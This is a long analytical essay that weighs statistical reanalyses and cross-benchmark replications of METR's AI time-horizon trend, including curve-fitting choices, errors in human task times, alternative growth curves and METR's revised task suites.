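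A METR researcher replied by fitting a cruder curve to the same data, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another reader estimated success separately around each task length, without fitting an overall curve, and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The critic then agreed that the logistic curve probably didn't matter. The METR researcher said the trend is exponential because the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and the models' overall scores rise at a roughly steady rate.

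Readers also checked METR's finding that task length accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates. Without the very short SWAA tasks, the figure falls to about 51%, though success declines slightly faster with each doubling of length. A METR researcher said this was expected, because length explains less when it varies less. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain nothing. This is fair, but it means the 83% depends heavily on comparing tasks that take seconds with tasks that take hours. Among the longer tasks, which matter most for recent models, length doesn't explain about half of the variation.

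### Choices that change the latest horizons

Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested many other ways of doing the calculation in March 2026. His review followed a mistake in METR's code, a penalty that made every success curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Barry found that METR's curve handles occasional failures on easy tasks poorly. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so each failure there counts heavily against it. The fitted curve is therefore flatter, which lowers the 80% horizon and can raise the 50% horizon. When Barry altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered model was strictly better.

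Barry therefore tried curves that allow for occasional slips, curves with no assumed shape, and a version of METR's curve with one slope for all models. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. When Barry left out one task family at a time and used each method to predict the model's results on it, the single-slope version did best.

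The other main correction is for random errors in the human times, which tend to exaggerate the longest tasks and so flatter models that pass them. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It adds extra random error to the task lengths, measures how the horizons change, and extends that pattern backwards to estimate the result with no error at all. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

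| Method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's, after the fix | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| METR's, adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| One slope, adjusted for errors | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min |
| METR's, adjusted for errors, private tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

The adjusted figures are uncertain. Barry couldn't rule out that correcting errors in task length would leave the 50% horizon unchanged, or that it would reduce the horizon by 60%. Still, nearly all the changes lower the estimate, so METR's headline figure for this model is probably too high even if its human times are right on average.

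Lowering the estimate from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes a little over one doubling. That would delay any forecast that starts from this model by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, and by about five if they double every four. The correction matters more for claims that growth has recently sped up. Errors in task length made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting them lowers the recent end of the trend line and barely changes the rest. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than any of these calculations, often a factor of two in either direction.

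### Four growth curves that fit equally well

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, examined whether the data can show what kind of growth the horizons follow. Moss estimated the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the growth of ability over time together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then fits a trend line to them. Moss's analysis also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

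Moss fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. One is METR's steady exponential, two allow the doublings to get faster, and one levels off. All four fit the data about equally well and differ only in their forecasts. The table gives the average predicted date for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% intervals. Moss included the 125-year horizon because the AI Futures Project uses a threshold of that size for an AI that can take over a company's programming.

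| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, with quickening doublings | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, free to speed up or slow down | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
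| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

If growth doesn't level off, the forecast dates for reaching a one-month horizon are less than a year apart, but those for a 125-year horizon differ by more than two and a half years. Kwa replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favor the exponential or a slightly faster power law. Moss then added the older models and still found little difference in fit. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and tiny changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

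This is a problem for forecasters, but it supports only part of Witkin's case. Moss estimates that, if growth is exponential, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. So the growth to date is fairly well determined, provided the human times are right. Moss treats those times as exact because the individual baselines were not available, and warns that this makes the intervals too narrow.

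Moss's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, was more disputed. It depends on a distinction between two meanings of "80% success". Suppose a model passes half of all one-hour tasks 98% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average success rate is 64%. On the kind of curve METR uses, a task halfway between the two groups in difficulty would have a success rate of 82%. Moss calls a horizon based on the task of middle difficulty "typical" and one based on the average over all tasks "marginal". For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds, while METR had reported about 15 minutes.

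Moss had assumed that METR's figures were typical horizons. Kwa and Barry considered them closer to marginal ones, because METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, hard and easy together, so the variation in difficulty already flattens the curve. Moss conceded that they weren't typical horizons, but doubted that they were marginal ones either. Barry had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for the leading models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's results differed because Moss had treated noisy estimates of task length like real baselines, which makes tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty. Experts' estimates of the 80% horizons fall both above and below METR's, so these horizons are clearly less certain than the doubling time.

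### Measuring AI against the baseliners' success rate

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with METR's baseliners. It defines a model's horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the baseliners' curve. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

The crossing point is 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. The logarithm of the crossing point is the gap between the two curves' starting heights divided by the gap between their slopes, so the crossing point can become extremely large when the curves fall at almost the same rate. The baseliners' curve has a slope of 0.38, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5.

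The author warns against taking Claude's estimated horizon of 444 billion minutes seriously and shows how sensitive it is to the human success rate on long tasks. If people with better incentives would succeed on half of all 16-hour tasks, instead of the baseliners' 22%, Claude's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes, slightly below the 39.4 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A measure this sensitive cannot show how close AI is to human level, at least until someone collects better human baselines, as the author also concludes. Witkin's complaints about the baseliners would badly undermine such a measure. They matter less for METR's own horizons, which use the times of the people who succeeded and ignore how many failed.

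### Equal multiples are not equal gains

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, published a reanalysis of all 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and 26 AI models. They question METR's assumption that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Their simpler model replaces that assumption with a flexible curve:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log *t*)

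As before, *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. The AI's ability is α (alpha), β is a slope shared by all the AIs, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. In METR's method, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it curve, as long as longer tasks never become easier on average. They use the same *f* for every AI, so all 26 sets of results help determine its shape. Barry had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model, and these predicted no better than METR's method.

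A second, more elaborate model gives each task its own difficulty and lets tasks in the same family be unusually hard or easy together. It also gives less weight to repeated attempts at the same task, because they tend to end the same way. In METR's data, an AI's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results on the fifth. Barry's single-slope version had beaten METR's published method on 11 of their 12 measures, and both new models beat the single-slope version on all 12. The gains are small for most individual AIs and come largely from those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the new models barely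 change the latest horizons.

The main finding is that *f* is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. METR's tasks in this range are all about equally hard for AI, although some take people 15 times as long as others. Outside this range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of length, as METR assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's graph. On a task of any length, an AI with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than an AI with a 4-minute horizon.

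The first GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet of late 2024 had one of about half an hour. Almost three of the doublings on METR's graph therefore took place in the flat stretch, where a doubling required little extra ability. The leading models had left that stretch by early 2025, so it can't have exaggerated their growth since then.

It isn't clear why the stretch is flat. The tasks may really be equally hard for AI, or METR's human times may be too noisy there to put them in the right order. The time baseliners spent reading instructions is an unlikely cause, because a fixed overhead would squeeze the recorded times closer together and make difficulty rise faster with recorded length.

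Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities themselves, without converting them into minutes. After they stretched and shifted this scale to fit METR's graph as closely as possible, the two sets of points were almost identical, with an R² of 0.996 (a perfect match would be 1). The abilities matched METR's horizons better than the corrected horizons did, probably because METR's straight-line method uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle hardly affects its estimate of overall ability. The error arises when METR converts that ability into minutes.

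METR's graph therefore works well for ranking AI models and showing how far apart they are in ability on these tasks, but it is less reliable for showing how long a task each one can do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that none of their statistical models uses release dates, so the calculation doesn't force the points into a line.

### What the reanalysis takes for granted

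A measure has *construct validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for time horizons to have it. First, the tasks must represent real work. Second, a single ability for each AI and a single difficulty for each task must describe the results well. Third, human time must mean the same thing on every task, and METR must have measured it properly. Fourth, human time must predict which tasks AI can do. Fifth, equal steps in human time must correspond to equal steps in difficulty, or analysts must correct for the difference.

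Nguyen and Fithian test the last two conditions and assume the first three. Witkin denies that METR's tasks represent real work and that its human times are sound. Better statistics can't settle either point, because any bias in METR's tasks or times carries over into a model fitted to them. Nguyen and Fithian also note that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid human time. They warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could become flat or steep again for tasks longer than those METR has now, whereas extending the line to a month assumes that it won't.

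Gregory Lewis doubts that AI capability has any good scale. Lewis sketched the argument in a comment under *How to game the METR plot* and developed it in an August 2026 critique that Nguyen and Fithian cite. Doubling a chess rating doesn't make someone twice as good at chess, and Lewis sees the same problem with AI benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% across METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. Measured by time horizon, Claude was roughly twice as good as GPT-5 and three times as good as o3. A graph of the scores would have shown a gain of less than ten percentage points over most of a year.

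METR's horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6. Taking hours as a direct measure of capability also leads to the strange conclusion that this one step was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Claude Opus 4.5.

A METR researcher defended the logarithmic scale in reply, arguing that complicated tasks are made of simpler ones, as a trip for groceries consists of driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time a human needs multiplies with each level, and an AI that moves up the levels at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing horizon. But the researcher saw no reason why an AI with twice the horizon should feel twice as good. Its user would step in half as often, but would have more code to read and stranger failures to sort out each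 time. The researcher guessed that on tasks much longer than the AI's horizon, doubling the horizon might speed up the work by a factor of only about 1.2.

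## What happens when the method is applied to other tasks

The statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data all used METR's tasks and human times. Applying the method to other tasks, timed in other ways, is a better test of Witkin's argument. If contractors paid by the hour dawdled over the long tasks, and this made growth look too fast, that distortion should disappear on a benchmark where nobody was paid by the hour. If the trend is similar there, hourly pay probably didn't cause it. This reasoning fails if both sets of tasks have some other fault that produces the trend, and Witkin dismisses METR's own replications on those grounds.

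### SWE-bench Verified

METR's first replication used SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. Kwa and colleagues took the results of six models from the benchmark's official records. For the human times they relied on annotators, who had sorted the issues into four ranges of length. Every issue in a range got the same length, from 3.9 minutes for the easiest to eight hours for the hardest, a range with only three issues in it. The six models came out like this:

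| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 min | 5.9 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 min | 17 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about sixfold on METR's tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was therefore only about 70 days, half as long as for 2024 models on METR's suite.

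The steeper trend depends heavily on the first two models in the table. Their horizons on SWE-bench Verified are around a minute, but no issue has a length below 3.9 minutes, so METR had to extrapolate its curve to estimate them. The annotators also guessed much shorter times for the easiest issues than METR's contractors took. With the contractors' times, the doubling time would be about 170 days, using the earlier formula for errors that vary with length. The replication therefore supports fast growth in 2024, but the doubling time could be anywhere from two to six months. METR timed people on only six of the issues, which is too few to determine which rate is right.

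### Nine domains

In July 2025 METR published *How does time horizon vary across domains?*, a wider comparison by Thomas Kwa and a coauthor, Cheng. It covered nine domains, including math contests, science questions, video understanding, self-driving cars and using ordinary computer programs through a screen and mouse.

These benchmarks weren't made to measure time horizons, so Kwa had to get human times from whatever data existed. For contest and science questions, he divided people's average time by the share who answered correctly. A question that takes 10 minutes and that half of people get right therefore counts as 20 minutes long. METR's own method would ignore the failed attempts. For video questions, Kwa at first used the length of the video, then found that answering a question about a video at least half an hour long took about three minutes with a searchable transcript.

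METR summarizes the result as similar exponential trends in other domains, at different absolute levels, but the growth rates varied widely. In Kwa's preliminary figures, the horizon on math contests had grown about fiftyfold in a year, doubling roughly every two months. Tesla's self-driving software had improved about sixfold in three years, doubling roughly every 14 months. The doubling time for METR's own tasks was in between.

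The horizon lengths differ even more. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa wrote that horizons were fairly similar for math and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models had trouble interpreting what was on the screen. The main benchmark for visual computer use is OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that people complete about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40%. A model that fails more than half of such tasks has a horizon of a minute or two, compared with 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 on METR's suite.

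A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, or three to four years of progress at METR's long-run rate. METR had left most visual work out of its suite, and that choice alone could explain a gap of this size between its horizons and those for an office job. Kwa's note gives a more extreme example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Nguyen and Fithian accordingly list the July study among the critiques of time horizons. The study supports the claim that horizons grow exponentially in many fields, but it doesn't justify applying the level on METR's graph to other kinds of work.

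### Do these benchmarks share METR's faults?

A reader of Witkin's essay in Transformer cited the July study as evidence that the trend holds outside software. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks had many of the same problems as METR's, some of them worse. He said that annotators had guessed many of the task times, the tasks were about as unrealistic, and the leading AI companies were "aggressively fine-tuning for all of them". He concluded that there were "too many correlated sources of error" for the other benchmarks to support METR's.

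How well this fits depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Source of the human times | Type of task | Is the result easy to score automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first suite | Mostly timed attempts by contractors and staff | Mostly written for testing | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' guesses, in four ranges | Real issues with public fixes | Yes |
| OSWorld | Measured times | Simple errands on a computer | Yes |
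| Math contests and science questions | Average times, adjusted for failures | Exam questions | Yes |
| Video questions | Video length at first, then rough corrections | Questions about a recording | Yes |
| Tesla's self-driving | Driving between human interventions | Real driving | No |

The complaint about guesswork is right about SWE-bench Verified and video, but OSWorld and the exam questions have times from real people. Guesses would also create a false trend only if they were too high for long tasks relative to short ones. They seem to be on SWE-bench Verified, which probably made growth there look too fast, but correcting them with the contractors' times still leaves a doubling time of about six months. Unrelated mistakes by annotators, contractors and exam-takers are unlikely to have all produced exponential growth.

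Witkin is mostly right that the tasks are unrealistic, although SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues and Tesla's cars drive on real roads.

His point about training is the most serious, because it could affect nearly every benchmark in the same direction. The growth rates fit it fairly well. Math contests, which showed the fastest growth, are about the easiest tasks to train a model for, since they need only text and have known answers. Growth was slowest in driving, which is much harder to practice and grade. The driving comparison is weak, though, because Tesla's software is a different kind of AI from a language model and comes from a single company that may not lead its field.

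METR's Rein conceded part of this on AXRP. Asked why the tasks center on software, he said it was "basically a legitimate concern" that models are worse at things developers haven't focused on, so a software benchmark overestimates their general ability. But he argued that if the training methods are general, companies could apply them to other work fairly easily once they had a commercial reason to. METR's trend would then be a preview of progress elsewhere. The July study supports this somewhat, but only in fields with a benchmark to train on.

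Witkin doesn't mention another shared fault. Kwa wrote in a January note that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Fields where AI isn't expected to improve soon are less likely to get a benchmark. Anyone who measures progress on existing benchmarks will therefore find more growth than they would on a random sample of human work.

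### Times from people racing to finish

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) repeats METR's calculation on tasks whose human times have almost the opposite bias. Project Euler is a website that publishes math problems to solve by programming and records how long after publication each user first submits the right answer. Holmes and Schmitt took the geometric mean of the five fastest times for each of 50 problems published between May 2025 and April 2026. These solvers were volunteers, not paid by the hour, who chose their own problems and competed for a public ranking.

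The AI results came from 3,840 attempts on the MathArena benchmark, using 26 combinations of model and settings. The best models as of April 2026 had 50% horizons of roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the leading horizon doubled about every 75 days (2.5 months). Jonas Moss estimated a slower doubling time of 4.3 months from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data.

Witkin expected METR's trend to become less steep if faster specialists supplied the times. Here the times came from some of the fastest specialists available, and growth was still very fast. Ordinary programmers' times on the same problems would make this better evidence, because they would show whether the specialists' advantage is larger on longer problems. The trend also covers only about a year of models, in a field where models have improved unusually quickly. Each problem has a single numerical answer that a program can check.

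Holmes and Schmitt say their human times are probably shorter than those a broader group of strong solvers would need. If such a group took three times as long on everything, the same AI results would give horizons of about 7.5 to 13 hours. The human times are also measured from when the site publishes the problem, even if a solver starts an hour later. So this replication supports fast growth on problems with checkable answers, but it provides little evidence about whether METR's particular horizons are right.

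### Thousands of workplace tasks

The biggest challenge to METR's method comes from a survey of ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of tasks by occupation. They kept tasks where AI might save at least 10% of the time and had GPT-5 write realistic examples, which 41 language models then answered. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing an AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits. The July 2026 version has more than 60,000 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

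The models' answers were acceptable 60% of the time, and the length of the task made little difference. Starting from a 60% success rate, a task ten times longer was about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same type of curve to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep, which would mean a drop of about 26 points. They found no clear relationship between length and success in half of the 22 job families. Even in computing and math jobs, the slope was close to the overall average.

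The title refers to this difference. If the curve is steep, AI quickly goes from failing at tasks of a certain length to succeeding at them, like a wave breaking. If the curve is flat, AI improves gradually at tasks of every length.

The paper also reports that task horizons doubled every 2.7 months, but this is not strong support for METR because the curve is nearly flat. As Mertens and colleagues point out, a small improvement in success then moves the point where the curve crosses 50% a very long way. If the models had improved by the same amount each year, but success had fallen with task length as steeply as it does on METR's data, the doubling time would have been around ten months. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025.

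The flat curve also makes the level of the 50% horizon meaningless. The estimates imply that this horizon was roughly 20 hours for the best models of mid-2024, while GPT-4o's was 9 minutes on METR's suite. At a doubling time of 2.7 months, the 20-hour horizon would have grown to over 900 hours by late 2025, or more than five months of full-time work. Over the same period, the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

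It isn't clear why the curve is so flat. The human times are guesses, a fault Witkin complains about, and nearly all of the raters made them after reading the AI's answers. Random errors in these times would flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which they consider implausible. Smaller errors could still matter. A rough calculation suggests that if the guesses were about as noisy as METR's own estimates of task length, the true slope would be about twice the measured one, though still only half as steep as METR's.

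The format may matter just as much. Each example was a scenario of about 150 words that included all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Workers in computing and math jobs said their tasks took 20 hours on average. Few 20-hour programming jobs produce just a page or two of text, so some of the models may have been describing the work instead of doing it. METR's tasks, by contrast, require an agent to carry out every step, and one mistake can ruin the result.

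Something similar happened with real programming jobs, however. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of 1,400 freelance tasks with the prices clients paid. Price should be a reasonable guide to the hours a job takes, but Kwa says in the January note that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

The survey supports neither METR's estimate of the time horizon nor its growth rate. It weakens the idea that AI has improved only on work that a program can grade, since experienced people graded these tasks and the scores still rose. But it also suggests that the time horizon may be a poor summary of that improvement, because the method works well only if longer tasks are much harder for AI.

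### Human times inferred from AI results

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how long tasks take humans without timing more people. They combined AI results on METR's first suite and other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, machine learning competitions and a set of professional tasks called GDPval. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it. On METR's tasks, this difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They used this rate to convert difficulty into minutes on the other benchmarks.

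By this method, the best models of 2025 had a horizon of about two hours, which doubled roughly every six months. Liu and colleagues describe this as independent validation of METR's trend, but they convert their results into minutes using METR's own human times. If those times are all three times too long, so is the two-hour horizon. An error that grows with task length would also carry over. If METR exaggerated the length of its longest tasks ten times more than that of its shortest, the corrected doubling time would be eight months instead of six. BRIDGE does add evidence of growth, since the models' underlying ability also rose steadily when other benchmarks were included.

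The study found that success fell more gradually with task length on GDPval and the machine learning competitions than on METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. GDPval's tasks come from 44 occupations, and an AI judge scored them. The gradual decline on GDPval fits what Mertens and colleagues found with human raters.

The other is a check on METR's human times. Cybench is a set of cybersecurity challenges from four competitions, with a record of how long the first competitors took to solve each one. Liu and colleagues predicted these times from AI results, using only METR's times to convert the results into human times, and 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the real figure. The competitors were racing to be first, so they were very unlike the slow generalists Witkin describes. If METR's times were many times longer than a specialist's, the predictions for Cybench should have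 been far too long.

This is the best support any of the replications gives to METR's level, though only for cybersecurity. Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved, so the check doesn't cover the hardest ones. It also assumes that models are no better at these contests than at METR's tasks of the same length. If developers had trained models heavily for such contests, the challenges would look easier than they are and the predictions would be shorter, which could hide an exaggeration in METR's times.

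## What METR's later task suites show

METR has changed the tasks behind its graph twice since the version Witkin criticized. It released Time Horizon 1.1 at the end of January 2026, the same month Transformer published his essay, and Time Horizon 2 in November. If a few bad tasks had produced the trend, it should have weakened as METR removed faulty tasks and added new ones.

### Time Horizon 1.1

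METR removed 15 of the suite's 170 tasks and added 73, bringing the total to 228. METR had left the added tasks out of the first paper, and they later passed its quality checks. They all come from HCAST, so the new suite covers much the same kinds of work as the old one. METR also revised the human times of 26 of the tasks it kept. The other 129, more than half of the new suite, have the same human times as in the version Witkin criticized.

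The added tasks worsened one problem Witkin had complained about, the use of estimates in place of measured human times. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26, up from eight in the first suite. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all the tasks, or about 66, as lacking a valid human time. The earlier share was about 12%.

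If these counts use the same definition, METR estimated the length of 84% of the long tasks but only about 20% of the shorter ones. The errors could therefore easily differ between short and long tasks, and Witkin's argument about the growth rate depends on such a difference. Five measured times are too few to reveal one.

### Old models on the new tasks

METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the first suite. It left out models that developers had withdrawn, that would have needed major scaffold changes, or that were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Seven of the results are shown here. The first-suite figures are the ones METR gives in this comparison, and some differ from those in the revised paper, which lists o3 at 110 minutes.

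| Model | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.0 | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

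The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so growth looks faster. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR gives these doubling times, with 95% intervals for the middle row:

| Models released | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
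| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The close agreement between the two trend lines since 2019 is weak evidence, because METR didn't test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite and both lines use the old horizons for them. Even GPT-5's 55% increase is less than two thirds of a doubling, which is small on a graph that spans about 13 doublings.

The change since 2023 matters more. A horizon that doubles every 165 days grows 4.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 131 days grows almost sevenfold. Newsroom America wrote in November 2026 that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the newer 131-day figure. METR's original figure was seven months.

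The new doubling time lies inside the old interval, but METR warns against treating that as strong reassurance. The interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two thirds of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are old. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. This supports, on a smaller scale, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's objection that GPT-4's horizon depends on which reasonable set of tasks one picks.

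Witkin can fairly cite the change as evidence that the recent growth rate is uncertain. But he expected a correction to show slower growth, and growth looked faster after METR removed or repaired its faulty tasks.

METR also switched the software that runs its tests from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To check the effect, it ran five models on the old tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with Inspect, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold suited them. On the new suite, though, each of the three models METR tested with both systems had almost the same horizon on each. For example, o3's was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. METR concludes that the switch explains only a small part of the changes.

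The choice of scaffold may matter more than this comparison suggests. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, much of the practical progress of 2025 came from better scaffolds, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR didn't test. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it can use. A horizon therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and some of the growth on the graph may come from the scaffolds.

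### Running out of hard tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. By then the best models were approaching that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online guide to the graph, gives a first estimate of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. METR lowered that estimate to about 12 hours when it fixed its code in March.

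In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, the METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 12. Time Horizon 1.1 had narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from about that width to a factor of four. The interval for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, is about as wide as the one for Opus 4.5 was before the update.

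To find where a model's success drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five.

Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but still treats the 14 solved tasks as evidence of rapid progress. This is a reasonable answer to Witkin's claim that the graph shouldn't change anyone's view. Even if METR had overestimated the length of all 14 tasks by a factor of two, the model would still have solved tasks that take a skilled person more than four hours.

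In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Getting from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year would take about three doublings in just under eleven months, or one every three and a half months. That pace is between the two recent growth rates on Time Horizon 1.1. Cotra also suspected that METR would struggle to create tasks hard enough to show whether the forecast was right.

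On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Metavert gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours. *Cyber lack of security and AI governance*, a commentary on AI news, points out that the 50% horizon revealed very little, because it was above the reliable range and about where the trend predicted. Mythos still failed often enough for METR to measure its 80% horizon, which was modestly above the trend. At 95%, every model scores low, because they all fail the same few tasks, including some short ones.

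The suite became uninformative at a 50% success rate while it could still compare models at 80%. METR could have extended the graph for a while by switching to 80%. But Alexander Barry had found that 80% horizons depend more on the choice of fitted curve than 50% horizons do.

### What a task of several weeks measures

*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. At the first suite's rates of $50 to $100 an hour, paying a person for one timed 40-hour attempt would cost $2,000 to $4,000 before bonuses. If half the attempts failed after using the full time, three successes would cost $12,000 to $24,000 per task. Thirty tasks would cost $360,000 to $720,000, compared with the more than $150,000 that METR spent on baselines for the first suite.

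Cotra points out that longer tasks tend to be easier to divide among workers, which creates a problem that money can't solve. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of work divides much more easily, and a software project of several person-years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a bigger project and assign pieces of it to the others. Their time horizon might then have no clear upper limit.

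Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to understand the whole could itself take two months. But if it works for a large class of software, a horizon of a few weeks would mean something different from one of a few hours.

One of Cotra's colleagues at METR proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need. This would change the measured growth rate even if METR timed every task perfectly. Suppose a ten-hour task takes ten hours however many people work on it, while a task that takes one person 1,000 hours takes a team 100. An AI that moves from the short task to the long one improves a hundredfold in individual time (6.6 doublings) and tenfold in team time (3.3 doublings), so the doubling time is twice as long in team time. Witkin's argument is about errors in the human times, but for very long tasks METR also has to choose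 between individual and team time.

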